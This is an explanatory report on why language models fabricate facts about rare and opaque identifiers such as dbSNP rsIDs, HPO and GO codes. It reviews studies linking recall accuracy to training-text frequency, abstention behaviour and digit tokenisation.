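# Why language models invent facts about rare identifiers, and what this means for predictions that rely on their knowledge

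## What is a rare identifier, and what counts as inventing a fact about it?

Scientific databases label their records with codes, or identifiers, so that researchers can be sure they all mean the same record. An identifier can stand for a gene, a symptom, a journal article or a single position in the human genome. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text that contains many of these codes. They can answer questions about a few well-known codes from memory, but for the rest they often give a specific answer that is false. This matters to anyone who gives a model a coded record, especially in genetics, where almost everything has a code.

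Suppose a user asks a model without web access what rs671 is. The code refers to a variant, or a place where people's DNA differs, in the gene ALDH2. The gene's enzyme clears a toxic product of alcohol. Many people in East Asia have the DNA letter A there instead of G, which leaves the enzyme nearly inactive and makes them flush when they drink. Researchers have studied the variant for decades, and a correct answer would include these facts.

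Now suppose the user asks the same question about an rsID drawn at random from dbSNP, the catalogue of small genetic variants maintained by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). An rsID is the identifier dbSNP gives each variant, written as "rs" followed by digits. The record for a random rsID holds a position, the alternative letters, often a frequency, and usually little else. A correct answer would give the position and the letters. A fabrication would sound like the answer about rs671. It might place the variant in a certain gene on chromosome 7 and claim that it raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, when the record puts it on chromosome 2 and no study has tied it to any disease. An abstention would be a statement such as "I don't know this variant," perhaps with advice to look it up.

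Researchers use "hallucination" for any false statement that a model presents as fact. Fabrication is the narrower case in which a model supplies a specific fact or code for which it has no basis. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,600 questions about genes, variants and DNA sequences and sorted the replies into similar categories. They counted a reply as a hallucination when the model understood the question and gave a confident answer that scored zero, and they called abstention "incapacity awareness". Their overall score subtracts a point for a wholly wrong answer and nothing for an abstention.

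Some replies are harder to classify. *ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026) mentions a model that denies any link between a variant and a disease although researchers have reported one. This denial is a false claim about the variant, even if it looks like caution, whereas "I do not know" is a claim only about the model. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Chromosome 1 makes up about 8% of the genome, so a model that always answered "chromosome 1" would be right for roughly one variant in twelve by chance. And a model that puts rs671 in the right gene but swaps the two letters has misremembered something it learned, which is different from inventing a gene for an identifier it did not see in training. A grader who sees only the answers cannot always distinguish these cases, and a hallucination rate like GeneTuring's combines them.

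### What a model keeps from its training text

A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as common words, pieces of less common ones, and small groups of digits. GPT-4's tokeniser groups at most three digits at a time, so it splits rs34637584 into "rs", "346", "375" and "84". During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. If many documents mention rs671 near ALDH2 and alcohol, the adjusted weights make those words likely after rs671.

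Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, without looking anything up. The weights are not a copy of the training text, and the model cannot search them for a record or detect that one is missing. After the words "this variant lies in the gene", some gene symbol is always the most probable continuation.

Retrieval makes the model's memory of an identifier matter much less, because it puts the facts in the prompt. The system that Mitsuhashi and colleagues built finds the rs number in a user's question, fetches the matching record from TogoVar, a Japanese variant database, and adds that record to the prompt before the model answers.

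### The main kinds of identifier

The variant rs34637584, a known cause of inherited Parkinson's disease, has names in several systems that geneticists use. The first four rows of the table below show names for this variant or its gene. The last two rows come from ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies with a code for every term. Clinicians use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to describe patients' symptoms, and biologists use the Gene Ontology (GO) to describe what genes do.

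| Kind | Example | Record | What a reader can tell from the characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsID | rs34637584 | A variant in the gene LRRK2 | Nothing about the variant |
| HGVS name | ENST00000298910.12:c.6055G>A | The same variant | The position in one transcript and the change of letter |
| Ensembl gene ID | ENSG00000188906 | The gene LRRK2 | That it is a human gene |
| Gene symbol | LRRK2 | The same gene | A short form of "leucine-rich repeat kinase 2" |
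| HPO ID | HP:0001250 | Seizure | That it is an HPO term |
| GO ID | GO:0006915 | Apoptotic process, a form of programmed cell death | That it is a GO term |

Laboratories submit the variants they find to dbSNP, which maps each one to the current reference genome and gives a single number, the rsID, to all submissions of the same type at the same position. Despite its name, dbSNP numbers short insertions and deletions as well as single-letter changes (SNPs, for single nucleotide polymorphisms). NCBI's *About dbSNP Reference (rs) number* describes the rsID as a stable accession, meaning that it stays the same when a new assembly of the genome shifts the coordinates. The number therefore carries no information about the variant's position, since a code that included the position would have to change with every assembly. Some numbers are later merged into others, so one variant can have an old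 number as well as a current one. Ensembl's *Data sources*, for the June 2026 release of the Ensembl genome database, lists about 20 million former dbSNP names that have been merged this way.

HGVS names follow rules set by the Human Genome Variation Society and are designed to be readable. In the example, "c.6055G>A" means that A replaces G at letter 6,055 of the coding sequence. Three letters of coding sequence specify one amino acid, so letter 6,055 is the first letter of the 2,019th triplet. The matching protein-level name is p.Gly2019Ser, which means that serine replaces glycine at position 2,019. A reader who had never heard of the variant could work out that position from the DNA-level name. The first half of the name, ENST00000298910, is an Ensembl transcript ID, and apart from its prefix it is as uninformative as an rsID.

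### How few variants anyone has written about

According to NCBI's *About dbSNP*, updated in December 2024, the catalogue contains over 1.1 billion reference SNPs, each with its own rsID. *The evolution of dbSNP* (Phan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these come from more than 4.4 billion submissions.

Papers discuss only a small fraction of them. *PubTator 3.0* (2024) introduced a resource that scans biomedical articles for genes, variants, diseases and chemicals, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues put the number of variants it identifies at about 2 million. Other tools find more. LitVar 2.0, a variant search engine run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), covers abstracts, full text and supplementary files, and NLM (2023) reported that its index held about 15 million unique variants. *Mastermind*, a 2020 paper on another variant search engine, reports 6.8 million.

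These counts are between 0.2% and 1.4% of 1.1 billion. The shares are rough because the tools search different files and also pick up variants that a paper describes only by their effect on a protein, some of which may have no rsID. The shares are also generous, because the tools count a single appearance in a data file as a mention. Fewer than 6% of the variants in *Mastermind*, or about 400,000 at most, appear in a title or abstract, and 23% appear only in supplementary material. A row in a supplementary table may contain only an rsID and a statistic, which would teach a model very little about the variant.

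A person who draws 100 rsIDs at random should therefore expect one or two that any paper mentions by the widest count, and most likely none by the narrowest. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Driven Feature Selection and Engineering for Genotype Data with Large Language Models*, criticise GeneTuring for asking which gene a SNP belongs to using 100 SNPs sampled from hundreds of millions. They argue that this overlooks how well models use what they know about familiar variants. This is a fair point about familiar variants, but real datasets also contain many unfamiliar ones. The largest genotyping chip that Ensembl lists reads about 4 million variants, twice as many as PubTator identifies in the whole literature. By that count, no paper discusses at least half the variants named in the columns of a dataset from this chip.

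dbSNP publishes a free record for every variant with an rsID, but for most variants, few documents contain sentences that connect the rsID to a gene or a trait. Shang and colleagues suggest that models do badly on SNPs because many are sparsely documented or not publicly available online. The dbSNP records rule out the second explanation for any SNP with an rsID.

### Rare and opaque

An identifier is rare for a language model when it seldom appears in text, whereas geneticists call a variant rare when few people carry it. Over 90% of dbSNP's variants are rare in the geneticists' sense, according to *Leveraging dbSNP for Screening Rare and Novel Genetic Variants*, a conference abstract. The Parkinson's variant rs34637584 occurs in about 36 of every 100,000 copies of the chromosome in gnomAD, a large international collection of genomes, and in about 3 of every 100,000 in a Japanese collection.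 Few people carry it, yet it is one of the best-known variants in Parkinson's research. A variant that a third of humanity carries can also be rare in text, if it lies in a stretch of DNA that nobody has had a reason to write about.

In this report, an identifier is rare when it seldom appears in the text a model learned from, though the thing it names may be famous. TogoVar has its own number for the Parkinson's variant, tgv45580587, which hardly anyone outside that database would use. "Seizure" is an everyday word in medicine, but its code, HP:0001250, appears mainly in data files and in papers about them. Outsiders can seldom count these appearances because, as Shang and colleagues note, the companies behind commercial models do not disclose their training data. The number of papers that mention a code serves as a stand-in for that count.

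Opacity is a separate property. An identifier is opaque when its characters give no clue to what it names. Most gene symbols are at least partly readable, and the well-known ones are also lexicalised, meaning authors use them so often in running text that they work like words. Biologists write "LRRK2 mutations" as easily as "insulin levels", but few people would use ENSG00000188906, another identifier for LRRK2, in a sentence.

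| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent in text** | LRRK2, ALDH2, p.Gly2019Ser | rs671, rs34637584, HP:0001250, GO:0006915 |
| **Rare in text** | OR2T33, or the HGVS name of a variant that no paper discusses | A random rsID, tgv45580587, ENSG00000188906 |

The rows are based on judgement rather than counts. The Ensembl ID and the two ontology codes are the hardest to classify because they appear very often in data files but rarely in prose.

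In the top right cell, rs671 shows that a model can learn an opaque code if enough text explains it. OR2T33, in the bottom left, is a little-studied gene whose symbol marks it as an olfactory receptor. A model with no memory of this particular gene could still give the true answer that it probably has to do with smell. A random rsID has neither enough text explaining it nor an informative name. Nearly every rare rsID is also opaque, so a poor score on random rsIDs cannot by itself show whether rarity or opacity caused it.

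### Predictions that depend on what the model knows

When a language model answers questions in words, a reader can check the answers against dbSNP. Some researchers use the model's memory less visibly, to choose the inputs for a prediction. In the ancestry experiment of Lee and colleagues, the data are a table with one row per person and one column per variant. The column headings are identifiers such as rsIDs, and each cell holds 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the less common version that the person carries. The task is to predict whether a person's ancestry is African, American, East Asian, European or South Asian. Before fitting a statistical model, the researchers give a language model the column headings and a description of the task, and ask it to pick the most useful variants.

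They write this step as S′ = T(S, p; θ), where S is the list of column names, p is the prompt, θ is the language model's weights, and S′ is the shorter list that the model T returns. The formula does not include the table's cells. When the names are bare rsIDs and the prompt adds nothing about them, anything the model contributes about a particular variant must come from θ.

This is a knowledge-dependent prediction because what is chosen or forecast depends on the model's parametric knowledge of the inputs, not on the data alone. Lasso regression, a standard statistical method for picking variables, works from the cells and the known ancestries, so shuffling the column names wouldn't change which columns it keeps. But if the names are shuffled before the language model sees them, its picks will point to the wrong columns. The model can also pick the wrong columns without any shuffling, when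 it wrongly associates an rsID with a population. The resulting list of codes looks just like one based on real recall and contains no false sentence for a reader to catch.

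## How does recall of a fact depend on how often the model has read it?

Random rsIDs are both rare and opaque, so people, cities and films are a better test of the effect of rarity alone. Almost all of them have readable names, but how often they appear in text varies widely. Language models answer questions about the ones that appear often far more accurately, and researchers have measured the difference in several ways.

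### Counting the documents behind a fact

Earlier work had noticed that models do better on frequent facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023, first posted in 2022) measured the effect across whole training corpora. The aim was to count how many training documents contained the answer to each trivia question. The study found these documents through entity linking, in which a program matches the names in a text to entries in a catalogue, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Searching for one particular sentence would have missed most of the documents, because writers can word a fact in many ways. The researchers linked 2.1 terabytes of text, as well as the questions and answers. A document counted as relevant to the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

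A document can mention both without connecting them. The researchers read 300 of the matched documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. So the raw counts are too high, but they still rank facts by how well the corpus covers them.

The main results come from BLOOM, a family of open models with a public training corpus, so the counts describe text that the models had read. The accuracy of the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. A second family of models and a second set of questions gave similar curves. The researchers dropped every question with no relevant documents because they assumed that a count of zero was a linking error. Their curves therefore don't cover a variant that no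 document connects with a gene.

The researchers also tested people who had the background text in front of them. These people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This suggests that the models' curve doesn't arise simply because questions about obscure subjects are harder.

A retraining experiment tested causation more directly. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large corpus of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the deletions made little difference there. The new model also trained for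 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so the experiment probably overstates the effect a little.

### Why larger models close the gap slowly

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size added about the same number of points to its accuracy. If this trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 weights to match people, several million times as many as the largest one has. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example of the scale needed, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain. The team did not expect more training text to help much either, because five times as much text usually brought small gains and independently collected corpora covered much the same facts.

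Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found even smaller gains from model size. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The questions cover 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights answered about 15% of questions correctly. The much larger GPT-3 answered 19% of these correctly, compared with 35% on the whole set. Most of the benefit of size came from questions about popular subjects.

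Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and a model that answers "red" to every question about colour will sometimes be right. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and showed no trend with popularity, which suggests that the models were using such clues. An rsID offers no such clue, so a model's accuracy on obscure people probably overstates how well it would do on obscure variants.

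Both studies tested models from 2022 or earlier, and recall has improved since. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked nine OpenAI models to state what they knew about 200 random Wikipedia subjects. They gave each model a score from 0 to 1, combining how much it recalled with how much of its output the study's sources supported. The score rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, with dips at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and most of the change came from recall. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot compare them with BLOOM's trend line. The figure of 10^18 weights is best read as a measure of how slowly size alone helped one family of models, not as a limit on later models.

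### Looking up the unpopular subjects

Retrieval helps most with the facts a model recalls worst. When Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph from Wikipedia to each prompt, a model with only 2.7 billion weights beat the unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the exact passage that contained the answer. Accuracy then fell as the number of relevant documents in the training data rose, as it had for people. Rare facts were therefore no harder than common ones when the prompt contained the right text, and may have been easier.

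A search can also return the wrong text. On 10% of PopQA questions, GPT-3 was right without retrieval and wrong with it. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in only 14% of these cases, compared with 42% across all questions. For example, GPT-3 correctly gave Michael Shelley's occupation as singer-songwriter from memory, but answered mathematician when the search returned a page about another Michael Shelley.

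The researchers therefore tried retrieving text only for subjects below a popularity threshold, set separately for each relation. The best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all subjects alike. Skipping unnecessary retrieval also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half.

The argument for skipping retrieval is weaker for genetic variants, because a lookup by rsID matches an exact number and cannot return a namesake. Even for a variant as famous as rs671, a database record is unlikely to mislead the model as the wrong Michael Shelley did.

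### Wrong answers and missing answers

Accuracy scores count "I don't know" and a fabricated answer as the same failure. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted them separately in *Head-to-Tail*. They wrote about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They ranked the subjects in each list by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. On the film site IMDb, where votes measured popularity, the top group had 767 titles and the bottom group had 7.5 million.

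The prompt told models to answer "unsure" if they did not know, and gave a question about an invented country as an example. The table shows the results for the most and least popular groups. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the unsure answers.

| Model | Subjects | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or empty | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Most popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 37% |
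| GPT-4 | Least popular | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Most popular | 29.4% | 17.2% | 53.3% | 37% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Least popular | 9.5% | 10.5% | 80.1% | 53% |
| Llama 2-70B | Most popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2-70B | Least popular | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 86% |
| LLaMA-33B | Most popular | 26.0% | 72.8% | 1.3% | 74% |
| LLaMA-33B | Least popular | 8.8% | 88.6% | 2.6% | 91% |

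All four models gave fewer correct answers about unpopular subjects. GPT-4 and ChatGPT also gave fewer wrong answers about them, because they replied "unsure" much more often. The two Llama models abstained at nearly the same rate for popular and unpopular subjects, and gave more wrong answers about the unpopular ones.

GPT-4 gave fewer false answers about obscure subjects in total, but the last column shows that its specific answers about them were more likely to be false. Someone who runs a list of rare identifiers through such a model would see many abstentions and would have good reason to distrust the remaining answers.

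These rates also depend on whether the prompt lets the model abstain. When Sun and colleagues removed the "unsure" option from the prompt in a check on 150 questions, ChatGPT's share of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points. Two studies can therefore report different wrong-answer rates for the same model if their prompts differ.

### Which measure of frequency predicts best

When a model's training text is secret, researchers need a proxy for how often the model has read a fact. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared several proxies on the same questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The table shows its measures alongside those of the earlier studies.

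| Measure | What it counts | Who used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | Mallen and colleagues | Tracks readers' interest, which changes over time |
| Votes, ratings or citations | Public attention to a film, book or paper | Sun and colleagues | Differs from one field to another |
| Language editions | Wikipedias that have a page on the subject or answer | Ni and colleagues | Ignores whether any text links subject and answer |
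| Co-occurrence in Wikipedia | Articles that mention both subject and answer | Ni and colleagues | Covers only a small part of the training text |
| Co-occurrence in training text | Training documents that mention both | Kandpal and colleagues | Requires a public training corpus |

Popular subjects tend to have popular answers and to share more documents with them, so the measures overlap. Ni and colleagues therefore calculated how closely each measure tracked accuracy after controlling for the others. Co-occurrence was the best predictor in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set that they report. Its correlation with accuracy was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it leaves much of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

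Basketball was the main exception. For two of the three models tested on it, the best predictor was the popularity of the player's true birthplace. The researchers suggest that players and their birthplaces appear together too rarely for weaker models to learn the link. Guessing may also contribute, because a model that names a big city whenever it does not know the answer will be right about players from big cities.

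Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy depends more on how many documents mention the subject and answer together than on how many mention only one of them. Across all questions, the number of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, correlates with accuracy. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, these separate counts did not predict accuracy. For a variant, this suggests counting only the papers that mention both the rsID and its gene.

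### What models answer when they are wrong

Ni and colleagues also found that when a model cannot recall where a player was born, it tends to name a well-known city out of the thousands possible. ChatGPT's typical wrong birthplace had a page in 186 language editions of Wikipedia, while the typical true birthplace for the same questions had a page in 75. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, so it gave the same small set of cities for thousands of players.

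The pattern was weaker for films and songs. Between 44% and 64% of the wrong answers from the five other models named someone more popular than the correct director or performer. Picking at random from people as well known as the correct ones would give about half. When ChatGPT named the wrong director for a film, that director was typically less popular than the right one. But it answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so these were its few errors in a field it knew well. Popular wrong answers seem most common where the model knows least, as is usually the case with rare identifiers.

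Some wrong answers were more closely tied to the subject. One example is a model naming a film's producer instead of its director. On questions about basketball players' birthplaces, between 33% and 47% of the wrong cities given by the other models appeared with the player in more Wikipedia articles than the true birthplace did.

If models treat variants in the same way, a fabricated answer about a random rsID should usually name a much-studied gene or a common disease. The answer would sound plausible because readers have often seen that gene or disease in true statements about other variants.

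Models also assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers when the two names involved often appeared together. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, the correlation between the model's probability and co-occurrence, the number of documents that mention both names, was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but it nearly vanished for basketball. A high probability can therefore reflect how often two names appear together rather than whether the stated relation between them is true. The co-occurrence count still helps to find errors, because correct answers usually have even higher counts. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.84 with the model's probability alone to 0.88 when they added the co-occurrence count.

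### Results from 2026

The studies so far asked fixed questions, mostly of models now several years old. Giordano and Razniewski's 2026 benchmark, BeQu, instead prompts a model to list everything it knows about a subject in short statements, or to return an empty list if it does not know the subject. A second model checks the statements against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model states.

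To test the effect of popularity, the researchers sorted subjects into three groups of 200 by the number of Wikidata statements about each one.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
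| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled more about the most popular subjects, while Llama 4 Scout recalled little about any subject. As popularity increased, precision fell for GPT-5.4, rose for DeepSeek V3.2 and barely changed for Llama 4 Scout. Together with *Head-to-Tail*, these results suggest that rarity lowers recall more reliably than it raises the number of false statements.

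A statement counts against precision if the sources don't confirm it, so GPT-5.4's falling precision does not show that it made more false statements about famous subjects. In the main experiment, which covered 20 models, the sources contradicted only 7% of statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted 44%. A model that gives many details about a famous person will include some that are true but missing from the passages checked.

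The prompt may also have shaped the pattern, because it told models that very popular subjects might need 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only 5 or 10. In a separate test, Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers. When they asked GPT-5.4 for more facts, its recall rose from 21% to 27% and its precision fell from 66% to between 52% and 55%. Recall and precision had changed in the same directions from unpopular to popular subjects.

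An open request also allows a model to state only the facts it can recall, such as three facts about an obscure village. When asked "Which gene is this variant in?", it can only name the right gene, name a wrong one or abstain. *Head-to-Tail* is therefore the better guide to what happens when a user asks for one specific fact about each identifier in a list.

Even BeQu's least popular subjects are well documented compared with a random rsID. Each has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 Wikidata statements. The benchmark's 100 invented subjects, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", are closer to an identifier the model has never read about. The correct response to each was an empty list, but GPT-5.4 returned statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 already have successors, so these rates may not hold for the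 newest models.

An empty list does not always mean that the model has nothing to recall, because how often it returns one depends on its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 real subjects at low effort but for only 15 at high effort. Higher effort raised its recall from 17% to 31% but lowered its precision from 71% to 54%.

### Errors on facts that a model does know

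One study appears to contradict the link between popularity and accuracy. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2-7B-chat for the same fact in up to four wordings. They focused on facts that the model got right under one wording and wrong under another. Less popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, had only slightly more errors, and the researchers report in the appendix that the relation was not significant. They also sorted about 200 errors into wrong names, uncertain replies and irrelevant text, and found much the same mix at every level of popularity.

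The choice of facts explains most of the apparent conflict. The study included a fact only if the model had answered correctly at least once, which excluded facts the model could never recall. Those facts cause the steep fall in accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found. The study therefore reveals little about why models fail to recall some facts.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for the correct answer inside the model by reading off the word that each layer favoured before the final output. The correct word ranked first in the earlier layers about 78% of the time when the model went on to answer correctly, and 31% of the time when it went on to answer wrongly. In most of the failures, then, the model had stored the fact but the wording of the question did not bring it out.

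Frequency therefore seems to matter most for whether a model learns a fact, while wording matters more for whether it produces a fact it has learned. A wrong answer about rs671 may be due to the question's wording, so rephrasing the question could correct it. Rephrasing is unlikely to help with a random rsID, because the model probably never learned the fact.

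## What does an opaque code add to the difficulty of a rare name?

An opaque code gives a model no hint of what it refers to, and the tokenizer splits it into pieces that thousands of other codes share. Most opaque codes are also rare, so it is less clear whether a model needs to see one more often than a readable name to learn a fact about it.

### How a tokeniser splits a code

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. This method splits numbers inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's tokeniser might have a single token for 710 but none for 711. Many developers have since set rules for digits. GPT-4's tokeniser has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Llama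 3.1 splits numbers the same way, according to *IGC* (2025), while the first two generations of Llama used one token per digit.

A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits the digits of rs12913832, a variant that strongly influences whether people have blue or brown eyes, into "129", "138" and "32". *Prior Knowledge Shapes Success When Large Language Models Are Fine-Tuned* (2025) reports that the Llama 3.1 tokeniser splits the digits of HPO codes in the pattern 123-456-7. The digits of HP:0001250, the code for seizure, therefore become "000", "125" and "0", and those of HP:0001251, the code for ataxia (poor coordination), become "000", "125" and "1". The two codes differ only in their last token.

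A tokeniser of this kind has 1,110 digit tokens (10 + 100 + 1,000), and dbSNP has over 1.1 billion rsIDs. An rs number with at least three digits must start with one of the 900 tokens from "100" to "999", so each of these tokens starts more than a million rsIDs on average. In HPO, about 6,500 codes start with "000". The same tokens also appear in prices, dates and doses. A model cannot associate the token "129" alone with a fact about eye colour, because that fact would be false for almost every other code that contains the token.

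The model must therefore tie the fact to one exact sequence. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector for "32" starts out the same wherever "32" appears. The model's layers then mix in information from the preceding tokens, so the vector at "32" also reflects "rs", "129" and "138". Only this combined vector can distinguish rs12913832 from rs12913831. Training has to adjust the weights so that this combination leads to eye colour and similar ones do not. Each document that explains the code gives training another chance to make that adjustment.

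A model can also learn only part of a sequence. In an example from *Prior Knowledge Shapes Success*, a model asked for the code for ataxia answers HP:0001259. The first two digit tokens are right, but one wrong digit in the last token makes this the code for coma.

The way a tokeniser splits numbers affects arithmetic. When Singh and Strouse put commas into addition problems so that the digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Better grouping can make the rules of addition easier to apply, but no rule connects an rsID to a gene, so regrouping its digits would not reveal the gene. Regrouping might still make the rsID easier or harder to memorise, which the arithmetic experiment did not test.

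Some specialised systems avoid shared pieces. *Unified Representation of Genomic and Biomedical Concepts through Multi-Task, Multi-Source Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes a model that gives every SNP on a chosen list its own vector, because SNPs are "independent concepts without any shared information". But the model has no vector for a variant outside the list, whereas a chatbot's tokeniser accepts any string of digits, including an rsID that does not exist.

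### Whether the number in an rsID reveals a position

An rs number does not encode a variant's position, and consecutive numbers can belong to unrelated variants. For example, rs333 is a deletion in the gene CCR5 on chromosome 3 that protects against HIV, and rs334 is the sickle-cell variant on chromosome 11. This happens because NCBI assigns each number after a laboratory submits the variant. An answer in the forum thread *How does SNP position numeration work?* compares the number to an auto-incrementing database key, which goes up with each new record.

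The number gives a rough idea of when the variant entered the catalogue. NCBI counted about 650 million human records in November 2018, so roughly 40% of today's records are newer. A record with a ten-digit number is probably recent, so researchers have had less time to write about it. Neighbouring variants may also receive similar numbers if a laboratory submits a batch in chromosome order. These are weak clues, and neither identifies a gene or a trait.

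### Asking a model for the code that belongs to a term

Much of the evidence on opaque codes comes from giving a model a term and asking for its code. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, did this with GPT-4, using terms from HPO and from the part of GO that describes cell components. They also gave it the names of about 4,000 well-annotated human proteins from the UniProt database and asked for each protein's accession number, an opaque code such as P04637, and separately for its gene symbol.

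The researchers estimated GPT-4's exposure to each term and code during training by counting its search hits in PubMed Central, a public archive of full-text biomedical articles.

| Code requested | Terms tested | Mean hits for the term | Mean hits for the code | Correct answers | Correlation between accuracy and hits for the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO ID | 18,800 | 22,255 | 1 | 8% | 0.33 |
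| GO ID | 1,839 | 72,887 | 17 | 33% | 0.31 |
| UniProt accession | 3,979 | 19,016 | 29 | 46% | 0.32 |
| Gene symbol | 3,974 | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% | 0.00 |

The accuracies for GO and UniProt come from the paper's counts of correct answers. One of the paper's tables gives 67% and 53% instead, which are close to the shares of wrong answers.

The terms are common in all four rows, but this helped GPT-4 very little. The correlation between accuracy and hits for the term was 0.03 for HPO and UniProt and 0.14 for GO. A model can read about ataxia thousands of times and learn what it is without ever seeing its code. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on how often the two halves of a fact appear together.

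The researchers then sorted the terms into 20 equal groups by hits for the code. For HPO, only the top group had good accuracy. A statistical model based on the hits classified 462 HPO terms as likely successes, and GPT-4 gave the right code for 57% of them and 7% of the other 18,338. For GO and UniProt, accuracy fell steadily as hits decreased. The number of hits alone separated right from wrong GO answers with an AUROC of 0.90.

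Gene symbols showed no such trend. Do and colleagues suggest that these symbols have become lexicalised, and that many are designed to be memorable, such as NEFL for "neurofilament light chain". However, their sample contained no symbols that were rare in the way HPO codes are. Even the three groups with the fewest hits averaged more than 100 hits per symbol, and accuracy on them was still above 80%. The 95% figure therefore shows that GPT-4 knew frequent, readable symbols, but not how it would do on readable symbols that are rarely mentioned.

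### Results from other coding systems

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same task on four resources. Two were new: Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, and ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right code.

| Resource | Labels tested | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
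|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

To measure exposure, the researchers counted the web pages that contained both the label and the code. Matching labels and codes appeared together most often for ICD-10 and GO, which is consistent with the higher accuracy on those two. Pythia probably scored zero on Uberon because 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes do not appear in PubMed, one of its known training sources.

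The researchers also sorted the GO codes into 50 groups by the number of web pages they appear on. GPT-4's accuracy rose with frequency and reached 100% in some of the most frequent groups, so a model can recall an opaque code if it has read it often enough. The correlation between the groups' frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98, but this is not comparable with the 0.31 that Do and colleagues found for GO, because averaging over a group hides the differences between individual codes.

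ICD-10 is a less clear case because its codes are only partly opaque. The first letter usually indicates the area of medicine, so codes for circulatory diseases begin with I, and related diseases have neighbouring codes. A model that has learned this pattern can narrow down the answer. ICD-10's lead over GO could come from this structure, from ICD-10's greater presence on the web, or from both.

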